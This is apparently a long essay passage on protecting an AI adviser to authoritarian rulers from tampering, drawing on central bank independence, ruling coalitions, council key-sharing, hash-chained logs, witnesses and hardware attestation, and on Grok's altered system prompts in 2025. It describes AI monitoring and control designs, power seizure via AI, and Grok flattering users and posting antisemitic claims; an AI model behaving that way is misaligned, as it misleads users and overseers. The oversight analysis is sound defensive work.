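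Some rulers seem to have recognized that legal independence could constrain them. In Egypt, after an open quarrel between the central bank's governor and the finance minister, a 2003 reform shortened the governor's term, made him report directly to the president and loosened the limits on lending to the government. This suggests that the old law had some effect, since President Hosni Mubarak would otherwise have had no need to weaken it.

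### How much power one man holds

Redwood examines which autocrats grant legal independence. Redwood scores personalism from 0 to 1 instead of sorting regimes into types, and the score rises with one leader's control over the party, the military and appointments to high office. The predicted score for legal independence was highest, at 0.43, where personalism was intermediate, compared with 0.38 where personalism was lowest and 0.39 where it was highest.

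A ruler with little personal power has strong colleagues who could make an independent central bank effective, and he fears that it might cut off money, criticise policy with authority or side with a rival. Several senior officials of Malaysia's central bank had to resign in 1998, when the finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was challenging the prime minister, and many people saw them as Anwar's allies. A ruler with great personal power has little to fear from an independent bank but also little to gain, because investors know that he can overrule it. José Eduardo dos Santos had tolerated partial independence in Angola but reduced it in a new constitution in 2010 as he concentrated power in his own hands.

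Rulers in the middle are secure enough to tolerate an independent central bank, but still need to reassure other powerful people that they will not take everything. Redwood's example is Kazakhstan, where President Nursultan Nazarbayev accepted a legally independent central bank and encouraged its leaders to train abroad.

The differences are small. Redwood estimates that letting a bank's board, rather than the executive, choose the governor adds about 0.037 to the score, so the whole rise from either end to the middle is only slightly larger than the effect of changing that one clause. The pattern also describes only what rulers write into law, and does not show that the law binds the rulers who grant the most independence on paper.

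Bodea and colleagues, using the four regime types, report that personalist dictatorships had the highest average legal independence. Redwood finds that highly personalist regimes score below moderately personalist ones, and that none scored above 0.52. The findings may conflict partly because the papers classify regimes differently. A single category for personalist regimes can contain moderately personalist ones, whose laws Redwood would expect to be stronger. Bodea and colleagues also list Belarus among party-based regimes with high legal independence, while Redwood gives Belarus in the 1990s as an example of intermediate personalism. In addition, Redwood's predictions account for other influences, such as neighbours' laws, while the ranking by Bodea and colleagues is a plain average. The papers agree that a strong law in a fully personalist regime would not restrain the ruler.

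### Getting lower rates without touching the law

An elected leader can also pressure a legally independent central bank into complying. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports by whether they described public pressure on a central bank. Populist governments were more likely than others to apply such pressure, unless financial markets constrained them. They were also more likely to get lower interest rates as a result, usually without a change in the law. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds* puts the effect for the most populist governments at 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points). That is about one ordinary rate cut, which hardly amounts to capture, although a government that keeps up the pressure may get more than one.

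de Haan (2025), reviewing this research, notes that Binder found higher average inflation where politicians put pressure on the bank, and no significant sign that legal independence weakened the link. The absence of a significant result does not prove that the law was useless, but a statute that reliably protected banks from pressure should have left some trace.

Newer research published by SUERF, a European forum for central bankers and economists, found instead that when populism rose within a country, the central bank's legal independence tended to weaken afterwards, but governors did not lose their jobs more often. A leader who can win concessions by pressuring the bank may not need a new law, and one who has changed the law may not need to dismiss anyone. Checking only statutes would miss the first case, and checking only dismissals would miss the second.

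Pressure can also hurt the leader who applies it. Demiralp (2024) argues in *Silence is golden* that public demands for low rates can backfire by unsettling the exchange rate and inflation expectations. An AI adviser has no such market penalty to protect it.

### Turkey's governors

Redwood treats Turkey as authoritarian, although the country still holds contested elections and its highest court sometimes rules against the president. In July 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan issued a decree that moved several powers over the central bank from the prime minister and cabinet to himself, according to Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree*. In July 2019 he removed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, a year before his four-year term ended, as Proto Thema's *Erdogan sacks Turkish central bank governor* (2019) reports. A later governor, Naci Ağbal, lost the post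 after openly investigating alleged misconduct by Erdoğan's son-in-law, a former finance minister.

Business Recorder counted five dismissed Turkish central bank governors in five years, and IESE, a Spanish business school, counts six since 2016. Some departures are hard to classify. Hafize Gaye Erkan left in February 2024 after about nine months, saying she had asked the president to release her, according to TRT World's *Ex-Amazon economist Fatih Karahan is new Turkish Central Bank chief*.

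IESE reports that Turkish inflation rose from 10 percent in 2019 to 85 percent in 2022, and blames the dismissals of central bank governors and legal limits on raising interest rates. Inflation also rose in much of the world in those years, though rarely by nearly as much. Erdoğan could see how markets reacted to each dismissal and kept dismissing governors, so even a visible and expensive penalty may not stop a ruler who thinks he knows better than the bank.

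In June 2024 Turkey's Constitutional Court announced that it had annulled the president's power to dismiss central bank governors early, on a challenge by the main opposition party. The court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the wider ruling. The government had issued the 2018 decree-law under an act that allowed it to adapt legislation to the new presidential system, and many of the provisions went beyond that purpose. The court objected to those provisions mainly because of how the government had made the law, so parliament could still pass similar powers by ordinary statute, and the court gave it a year to do so.

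Erdoğan's justice minister said the ruling would leave the president's powers intact (Hürriyet Daily News, *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*), and an adviser said Erdoğan could still sack governors (Central Banking, *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals*). In July 2025 parliament restored his power to appoint university rectors, which the ruling had also taken away (Scholars at Risk, 2025). He continues to appoint the central bank's deputy governors by decree (TRT World, February 2026), and he sets the pay of its senior managers, according to the bank's annual report (CBRT, *Governing Bodies*).

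Fatih Karahan, who succeeded Erkan, was still governor in November 2026, when Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's central bank says could opt for tax measures to support lira* put annual inflation at 29.8 percent. His long tenure might mean that the bank has recovered some independence, or that Erdoğan, after the inflation of 2022, wants roughly the same interest rates as Karahan. Only a disagreement between the president and the governor would help show which explanation is right.

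### An adviser's charter under each kind of regime

No autocracy is known to have given an AI adviser a charter comparable to a central bank's, so the table extrapolates from banks.

| Regime | What happened with central banks | What to expect of an adviser's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant party, weak leader | Legal independence restrained spending, and rulers tended to grant less of it | The ruler resists a strong text, but one that exists may hold while other party leaders want it to |
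| Intermediate personalism | Highest legal scores in Redwood's data | The strongest text, with uncertain force |
| Fully personalist | No detectable effect on collapse or spending | No charter, or one for show |
| Military or monarchical | No effect on collapse, and none found on spending under military rule | Hard to predict, since a junta or royal family might enforce it |

The first row is the most useful but the least encouraging. A charter is most likely to work where the ruler has colleagues strong enough to defend it, but that is also where he has the most reason to refuse it.

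Bodea and colleagues' estimates of the risk of collapse should not be applied to an adviser, because their mechanism depends on the power to refuse to lend money, which an adviser does not have. An honest adviser could still endanger a dominant-party ruler, for example by showing his colleagues that his plan will fail. It could also save him by talking him out of the plan. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

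Bodea and colleagues point out that central bank governors and their staff also learn an international professional norm, which includes controlling inflation and resisting politicians, so when the law gives them room they know how they want to use it. The custodians of an AI adviser's configuration have no comparable profession, so a charter might protect a technician who has no particular view on whether the president should be able to rewrite a forecast.

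Outsiders also have less reason to demand a good charter, and no lender is known to ask who may edit a cabinet's AI system. This weakens the main motive autocrats have had for granting legal independence.

Measures of de facto independence transfer better. Custodian turnover would correspond to governor turnover and be just as ambiguous. Shifts in the adviser's estimates after the ruler makes his wishes public would more closely match interest-rate concessions. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a quick victory at 20 percent, the ruler gives a speech predicting one, and a week later the estimate is 35 percent with no new military evidence. An inspector could ask the question again with the speech removed from the adviser's sources. If the estimate returned to 20 percent, the speech had moved it, even if the charter guaranteed the adviser's independence. The inspector would need access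 to the adviser's sources and enough protection to report the result, and in a dominant-party regime only the ruler's colleagues could provide that protection.

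## Ruling coalitions and collective leadership as enforcers

A ruler's colleagues can restrain him even though no law places them above him, because he needs them to govern. Generals command his troops, party secretaries run his provinces, and the head of his security service carries out his arrests. Political scientists call this group the ruling coalition, and since 1945 its members have overthrown far more dictators than popular uprisings have. If they cared about honest advice, they could impose the penalty for tampering, C, that a court or parliament might impose elsewhere.

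### Why allies need to meet

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik describes a dictator and his allies who share power without an outside party to enforce the bargain. The dictator can use his office to take more than his share, for example by giving his cousin a ministry that belonged to an ally's faction. The allies may try to deter him by threatening a coup. Each time he gets away with it, he gains followers and they lose them, which makes his next attempt safer. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the threat of a coup can still deter the dictator, and established once he is too strong to be deterred.

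A dictator's allies cannot punish a breach they don't know about, and secrecy makes breaches hard to detect. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help allies stay informed. Officials who attend regular politburo meetings learn who has received which post, and they notice when the ruler cancels a meeting or a colleague is absent. The meetings can also protect the ruler, because allies who know what he is doing are less likely to start a coup over a rumour.

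An ally who has seen a breach still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose a ruler has five powerful ministers, any three of whom can remove him together. A minister who joins a successful attempt gains 6, and one who joins a failed attempt loses 30. If he thinks each of the other four has a 60 percent chance of joining, the attempt has about an 82 percent chance of success, and his expected loss from acting is about 0.5. If he puts each colleague's chance at 70 percent, the attempt has about a 92 percent chance of success, and his expected gain is about 3. A modest increase in each minister's confidence that the others will join can therefore determine whether the ruler faces a threat of removal. Sending them all the same paper can increase that confidence, because each then knows that the other four have seen the breach too.

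Boix and Svolik put less weight on such beliefs than this example does. In a 2009 working version of *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, they attribute the credibility of the threat to the allies' political opportunities, not to how the allies coordinate their beliefs. If they are right, a council whose members control no troops, money or offices can fail to restrain the ruler even if it meets every day and reads every paper.

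### What a ruler gains from a court that can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why an ambitious ruler might want supporters who can depose him. To win power, he needs them to take risks now for rewards he can pay only later. Once he has won, he needs them less and is tempted not to pay. Supporters who foresee this will not fight for him, so he can recruit more of them if they can punish him for not paying.

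In Myerson's numerical example, ruling an island brings in 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains. Fighting costs a captain 5, so he will fight only if promised 2.5 a year. The ruler therefore owes his captains 75 a year and keeps 15. With later income discounted, keeping this promise is worth 100 to him. Paying nobody is worth 360, because he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger beats him.

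Myerson calls a gathering of captains a weak court if they can respond to a ruler's cheating only by refusing to fight next time. That threat cannot stop him from cheating, and the captains know it. A strong court can depose the ruler as soon as he cheats one of its members. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he pays, and the captains believe that he will. In Myerson's example, an absolute ruler, whose captains never talk to each other, cannot credibly raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. With a weak court, the limit is about 16. With a strong court, he can raise an army against a rival with as many as 38.

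Myerson adds that a court can enforce rules unrelated to its members' pay. The members only have to see the violation and lose confidence in the ruler because of it. A rule against altering an AI adviser could work this way if ministers took a secret edit as a sign that the ruler would cheat them next. They would be more likely to see it that way if he had often promised, in front of them, to leave the adviser alone.

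The argument assumes that the ruler will need volunteers again. Myerson discusses Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who terrorised their courtiers and kept them too suspicious of each other to resist. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. That may be true, but an AI adviser's custodians could misjudge a leader just as easily.

### Chile's four commanders

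Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* argues that a junta of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police kept much of the power in the Chilean dictatorship of 1973 to 1990. Most accounts describe the dictatorship as the personal rule of General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander. In 1974 and 1975 the four commanders wrote rules for themselves. Pinochet secured the presidency, but the junta could pass laws only by unanimity, so he could not change a law that another member wanted to keep.

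When Pinochet later tried to take over lawmaking as well, the commanders of the navy and air force stopped him. The resulting compromise, the 1980 constitution, left the junta as it was, created a constitutional court, and provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should be president for the next eight years. In 1985 the court ruled, against the government's wishes, that an independent electoral tribunal had to supervise the vote. Pinochet could not get around the ruling without the other commanders, and they let it stand. He lost the plebiscite. On the night of the count, before the government admitted defeat, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told journalists that the opposition had won.

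Barros's evidence is unusually good for a study of a dictatorship, because the junta recorded and transcribed its meetings and a retired officer lent him the transcripts. They support his view that the rules worked because each commander controlled his own service. Chile's armed services had long been independent of one another, so an admiral who opposed Pinochet still commanded the navy.

The rules protected the commanders only from each other. Barros finds that before the constitution took effect, nothing checked the four commanders when they agreed. The courts did not protect people from the repression that followed the coup, and the junta manipulated the law to deflect foreign pressure over human rights. An AI adviser under such a junta might have been safe from Pinochet, but all four commanders would have had reason to stop it from counting the missing. The commanders' own seats were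 not entirely secure either, since in 1978 Pinochet and two of his colleagues dismissed Gustavo Leigh, Matthei's predecessor, who had been Pinochet's main opponent in the junta.

### When colleagues silence the messenger

Mao's Great Leap Forward, the attempt to rapidly industrialise China between 1958 and 1962, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In July 1959, during a meeting of party leaders in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the campaign's failures. Mao distributed copies to the whole meeting and denounced the letter. Most of the other leaders joined him, and Peng lost his post. The party then turned on officials who had reported similar problems, and the famine continued for about two more years.

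Mao himself circulated the letter, so every leader saw the bad news and knew that the others had seen it too. By the reasoning in the five-minister example, this should have helped them act together. Instead, they used the opportunity to prove their loyalty, presumably because each expected the rest to do the same. Some had also promoted the campaign and would have shared the blame for it. If an AI adviser had written the letter, these same leaders would have voted on whether to change its instructions.

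Collective leadership does not help much, either, when every member hopes to gain from the same mistake. Argentina's junta of three service commanders invaded the Falklands in 1982. Egorov and Sonin call the defeat that followed highly predictable, though they mention an argument that the junta had reasons to expect a muted British response. An honest forecast might not have stopped the invasion, because all three commanders stood to gain from a victory.

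### How China's norms lapsed

After Mao's death in 1976, his successors tried to prevent anyone from holding as much power again. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. The Politburo Standing Committee, a group of five to nine men, was supposed to make major decisions collectively, and by the 2000s members who were 68 or older at the time of a party congress customarily retired. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in 2012. When Svolik published his book on authoritarian rule that year, China could still serve as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leader.

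The norms lasted only a few years longer. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. In October 2022 Xi, aged 69, began a third term as party leader with a new Standing Committee made up largely of his allies.

Several things made this easier than it would have been in Chile. No law set a retirement age, and the party leadership, which matters more than the presidency, had never had a term limit. Standing Committee members did not command separate armed services. An anti-corruption campaign had also jailed powerful figures, including the former security chief Zhou Yongkang, one at a time. Each time, a colleague could tell himself that he was safe, or that somebody else would object if things went too far. The norms may also have worked only while Deng Xiaoping and other party elders were alive to back them.

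For an AI adviser, the Chinese case is probably a better guide than the Chilean one, because rulers more often have colleagues whose influence depends on custom than colleagues who command their own military forces. A rule that several members must consent to each change could remain unchanged on paper but stop constraining the ruler once he or she had chosen all of them.

### Giving the adviser to the whole council

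One design that follows from these cases places the adviser under the ruling council instead of the ruler's office. The adviser sends every estimate to all members at the same time, several members must approve any change to its configuration, and any member may question it.

Simultaneous release stops a chief of staff from withholding an estimate or forwarding only the most pleasing of twenty answers. The ruler could still keep a private copy of the adviser, but he could no longer slant the ministers' copy without their consent. He would probably ask to see each estimate an hour early to avoid surprises. The rule should not allow this, because an hour is enough time to call the ministers and tell them what to think of the estimate.

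A council could enforce joint consent by giving each member a digital key and having the software refuse a new configuration until enough members had approved it. In a council of seven that contains the ruler and three of his protégés, a rule requiring four approvals lets him change whatever he likes. If the rule requires six, he must win over two of the three independent members. If it requires all seven, any member can protect the adviser, but one who is ill or obstinate can also block the replacement of a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

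A better rule might make changes hard to approve and easy to undo. Six members would have to approve a new instruction, but any two could restore the previous configuration while the council discussed it. At worst, the two could restore a version that six members had once accepted. The keys would not stop an engineer who could reach the servers directly, or a security chief who frightened ministers into handing over their keys.

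Members should also be able to read the exact text they are voting on. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024), a theoretical paper about leaders and the people who must enforce rules against them, finds a link between majority decisions and transparency. Majority voting should probably be paired with transparency here too, since a minority that cannot see an approved instruction cannot raise specific objections to it.

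Council members need the right to question the adviser themselves because a ruler could follow every other rule and never ask whether a war will be short. But members will hesitate to use this right. If the answer goes only to the minister who asked, he gains private advice that his colleagues cannot check. If it goes to everyone, a finance minister who asks what happens after a failed invasion reveals to the ruler that he expects the invasion to fail. The council's staff could submit questions without names, but seven people who know each other well would often guess who asked. It would be safer to have the adviser answer a fixed list of questions before every major decision, so that no member has to risk asking them.

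### Why the ruler might refuse

Shared access to a good adviser would also help plotters. A minister could ask which garrisons would obey an order to arrest the president. Even if nobody asked that, an honest estimate that the ruler's war will fail would give every member the same reason to remove him at the same moment. In the five-minister example, that estimate could raise each minister's confidence in his colleagues from 60 to 70 percent, enough to make a coup worthwhile. The ruler could forbid questions about his own security, but he could stretch that ban to cover almost any awkward subject, from bread prices to army pay.

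The leader might also accept the council and fill it with people who pose no threat. In Egorov and Sonin's theory, the adviser can be a single person or a council, and the leader chooses how well informed it is. They point out that the rulers behind many disastrous decisions had councils, expert advisers and professional officials.

By Myerson's argument, a ruler has reason to accept such a design when he needs people to trust him, which is most likely while he is gathering supporters or after a disaster has weakened him. China's leaders adopted their norms of collective leadership after a disaster. A ruler who has been secure for ten years has little reason to agree, so there will probably be few good times to propose one.

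Members of the coalition may also want to deceive the ruler. Ministers who are all stealing from the same fund could agree to instruct the adviser to avoid the subject. Any change should therefore require the ruler's key as well as his colleagues' keys, so that he and they can veto each other's changes.

AI might also make the coalition less necessary. In Myerson's model, the captains can restrain the ruler only because he needs them in the next battle. If software could do the surveillance and policing that now require thousands of loyal officers, their refusal to serve would be a weaker threat. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the American president and the Chinese general secretary could most easily use AI to seize power permanently because they already hold so much of it.

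### Which regimes could support it

A council that supervises a leader's AI adviser needs members with power of their own. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes them possible challengers. A seat on the council would give little power to someone without a ministry, budget or command.

In dominant-party regimes, the party may be able to protect an AI advisory system from the leader, and evidence on these regimes' central banks supports this. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* explains why a party might succeed where a court or legislature would not. Courts and legislatures respond to whoever appoints them, and in a dictatorship that is usually the dictator. If he hands control of appointments to a party, his allies can expect to keep their share of power, and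 he cannot easily replace the members who control access to the system. This works only if the party chooses its own officials, and China's experience suggests that a strong leader can regain control of those appointments.

Military juntas with separate services could also support such insulation, as long as the commanders do not all want the same war. Regimes that came to power by rebellion are a less obvious possibility. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders during the fighting, and that this shared history makes later promises between them highly credible. But an arrangement that depends on these relationships may not last once the original leaders and commanders are gone.

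The design would probably work best in a parliamentary democracy, where ministers and members of parliament can remove a prime minister without a coup, though courts and a press would also help there. In a personalist regime, the ruler can dismiss every member of the council, so it would not matter who held the keys.

Members who want to know whether the arrangement still works could watch for several changes:

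- The ruler fills vacant seats, or replaces the heads of the army and the security service, without asking the council.
- Members lose their posts one at a time, and those who remain approve each dismissal.
- The council meets less often, or estimates reach some members late or with a covering note from the ruler's office.
- Every change to the adviser's configuration passes unanimously, and nobody asks what it is for.
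- Members stop sending questions.

Unanimous votes may only mean that the changes were sensible. The custodians could test this by occasionally submitting a change that plainly favours the ruler, such as an instruction to ignore casualty reports, and withdrawing it after the vote. If nobody refuses, members have stopped reading the changes or have become afraid to object. The council would have to approve these tests in advance, and the custodians would have to keep the dates secret from the ruler. The most urgent warning sign is the ruler choosing council members himself, because if the remaining members wait for a clearer sign, they may be too few to stop him.

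## Tamper-evident records of what an adviser was told to do and said

Several of the safeguards described so far need a record that the leader's staff cannot secretly rewrite. A committee cannot review a signed entry that an aide has deleted, and nobody can score a sealed forecast fairly if someone replaced it after the war began. Governments have traditionally relied on archives and trustworthy clerks, but the leader often controls the archive and employs the clerks. He can still alter or destroy a tamper-evident record, but not without leaving evidence that outsiders can check.

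### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the file is one sentence or a ministry's whole archive. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the hash of the first. An inspector who recorded a memo's hash in March can therefore hash the memo again in December and tell whether anyone has changed it, without having kept a copy.

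To protect a sequence of files, the record-keeper includes each entry's hash in the next entry. Suppose entry 41 records the adviser's standing instructions and entry 42 records an answer. If an aide later edits entry 41, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 42. The aide can update that copy, but this changes entry 42's hash and breaks the link to entry 43, and so on up to the latest entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

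*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a chain like this to log every decision. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether a row is missing or altered. But an aide with full access could rewrite every row from 41 onwards in seconds, and the new chain would pass the check. Only someone who had kept the latest hash from the old chain would notice. The record-keeper therefore has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals, which engineers call anchoring. Each deposit can be a single 32-byte hash that covers the whole history up to that point, because each hash depends on everything before it.

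### Proving that one entry is present

Checking a single old entry against the latest hash in a chain means recomputing every link in between. A Merkle tree requires much less computation. The keeper of an eight-entry log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, he supplies three hashes, one for the third entry, one for the first pair, and one for the last four entries together. The checker hashes the fourth entry himself, combines it with each of the three in turn, and sees whether he arrives at the root.

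Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the entries' hashes would take more than 33 million bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

The same tree can show that a log has only grown. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven, and four hashes are enough to prove that the first three are unchanged.

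These proofs contain only hashes, so the checker does not see the other entries. Hashing hides long text well, but short entries can be guessed. If an entry contains only "20 percent", an outsider can hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The keeper prevents this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only to people allowed to read the entry.

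### How the web checks certificates

Web browsers already depend on logs like this. A bank's website presents a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches that the encryption key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and in principle any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders used one of them, DigiNotar, to issue false certificates, which the owners of the affected sites could not easily discover.

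Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. In 2016 Google's browser, Chrome, began requiring logging for all new certificates from the authority Symantec, which had issued 187 without the site owners' knowledge. Chrome extended the rule to every authority in 2018. The logs now cover billions of certificates.

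Laurie and colleagues point out that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and that the standard does not cover what a site owner does after finding one. Certificate Transparency is effective partly because browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, which gives every certificate authority a commercial reason to comply.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a newer design in which certificates are themselves proofs of inclusion in a tree, so none can be issued without being logged. Google is testing them now and plans to start public use in 2027. An AI adviser could likewise refuse to load new standing instructions unless they came with proof that they were already in the log. An aide who wanted to change the instructions secretly would then also have to tamper with the software that checks the proof.

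### Witnesses

A record-keeper can deceive people without altering any entries by keeping two logs. He could show ministers a log in which the adviser's instructions were never edited, and show technicians another that contains the edits. Each log would pass every check, and the deception would be discovered only if the two groups compared root hashes. Laurie and colleagues concede that their system cannot rule this out by itself.

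A witness is an independent party that remembers the last log root it saw and signs a new one only after checking that the log has grown without any earlier entry changing. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, witnesses do not check what the entries contain. A witness to an adviser's log would therefore see no secrets and need no security clearance.

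The number of signatures readers require should be high enough that a ruler can't get two versions of the log accepted, but low enough that he can't block the log. Suppose he controls two of seven witnesses. Those two will sign both versions, but the five honest witnesses will each sign only one, so the most even split gives one version five signatures and the other four. If readers require four signatures, both versions can pass. If they require five, only one can. If they require six, his two witnesses can block the log by refusing to sign, so five is the right number.

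Members of a ruling council could each run a witness, as could a court, an opposition party or a university. In a personalist regime the ruler may control all the witnesses, and then their signatures give no one else reason to trust the log. Even if the witnesses are honest, he can stop sending them new roots, and they will know only that the updates have stopped.

Witnessing is less mature than logging. The open-source project transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world have installed 15 of its dedicated witness devices, but a single team is responsible for all of them. According to its 2026 documentation, which lists witnesses for testing, the team is still preparing the witness meant for production use.

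### What an adviser's log would hold

| Event | What the entry would contain |
|---|---|
| Someone installs or replaces the model | Hash of the model's weights, the supplier's version name, who installed it and why |
| Someone changes the standing instructions | Old and new text, author, people who approved the change, stated reason |
| Someone adds, removes or edits a data source | Name of the source, hash of its contents before and after, who changed it |
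| Someone gains or loses access | The person, the rights, who granted or withdrew them |
| The adviser answers a question | Hashes of the question, the documents it used and the answer, and the number of the configuration entry in force |

Logging every answer would let an inspector catch a chief of staff who asks the same question twenty times and sends the cabinet only the reply he likes best. The inspector could compare the cabinet's paper with all twenty answers. Linking each answer to a record of the system's configuration at the time would also show whether someone had changed the instructions just before a forecast became more favorable.

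The questions and answers can stay encrypted in the adviser's office, while the witnesses receive one root hash each evening. An investigator studying an invasion ten years later can hash the adviser's estimate and check it against the root the witnesses signed to confirm that nobody has rewritten it since. A scorer could use the same check to confirm that a sealed forecast dates from before the event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that encrypts contents by default, lets the operator disclose one entry at a time, and aims to add less than a millisecond to each event. If a law required the government to log its use of AI, as Forethought proposes, the technology would not be the main obstacle.

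Features that protect privacy could also help a leader hide advice. *aiAuthZ* allows an operator to erase the contents of old entries while the chain of hashes still verifies, which is useful for personal data. A leader could use the same feature to erase an estimate that embarrassed him. The log would show that an answer had been erased, but not what it was. To prevent this, a second office could hold an encrypted copy of every entry, with the key split between that office and a third office.

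The most serious weakness is that a hash cannot reveal that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in an AI agent's records. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the problem is general because a hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that readers of a log run by the organisation under scrutiny still have to trust that organisation.

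An adviser's log should therefore be kept in a gateway that every question and answer must pass through and that is run by people outside the leader's office. The leader may object that this gives strangers access to his conversations. The gateway could encrypt each message on arrival and pass on only the hash, but he would have to trust that it did.

### Proving which model answered

If a log lists version 7 of the model as the author of a paper, readers have only the operator's word for it, because a technician could log one model and run another. With hardware attestation, they rely on the chip manufacturer instead to vouch for which model ran.

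Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operating system cannot read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check remotely what software is running in one. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Grant applicants could use this method to confirm that the approved model had judged their proposals, without seeing the model itself, and ministers could use it to check an AI adviser.

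Basic attestation shows what software a machine has installed, but not what the machine then computes (*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, 2026). Newer designs also cover the computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) produces a signed statement that ties the model's weights, its standing instructions and the input to one particular output. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds the model's score on a test. A cabinet paper could then include proof that its forecast came from the approved model under the logged instructions, and that this model had passed a check for sycophancy.

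Attestation still requires trust in somebody. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that it shifts trust to the chip manufacturer and whoever verifies the signature. The paper also warns that attesting how a machine started up does not identify the model, and that not every deployment hashes the model itself. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that attestation relies on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from indirect measurements. The method also works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's or Amazon's own. A state that owns the data centre has more opportunity than most to attack the hardware.

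*Beyond Training* (2026) rates the technology as "near-term" for AI services. Cloud companies already rent out the chips, but neither Google nor Amazon offers attested answers through its main service for running AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such an option. The paper estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. A government that runs an open model on its own machines could start sooner.

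Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are far too slow for daily use. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient such system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary deployment takes to read the prompt. It also proves the answer of a simplified version of the model, which can differ from the real model's answer, so an honest operator sometimes cannot produce a proof.

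### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X, is the best-documented example of small configuration changes altering an AI system's answers. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing a chatbot's standing instructions can alter its behaviour quickly without a full update.

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's instructions, which xAI left readable, told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out. He also said he was glad the instructions were open.

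Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible, but it promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

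Publishing Grok's instructions did not prevent its next failure. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI updated the public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days it was posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler. xAI blamed other instructions, which it said an update had mistakenly restored for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them. One told Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and xAI found that this led Grok to reinforce whatever views a user already held. An aide might write a similar instruction for a president's AI adviser, thinking it merely polite.

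The programmer and blogger Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published instructions. The company updated the public copy by hand, and nothing tied it to what Grok was running. xAI's record was tamper-evident in the sense described above, because GitHub links each version of a file to the previous one by hashes, but it was incomplete.

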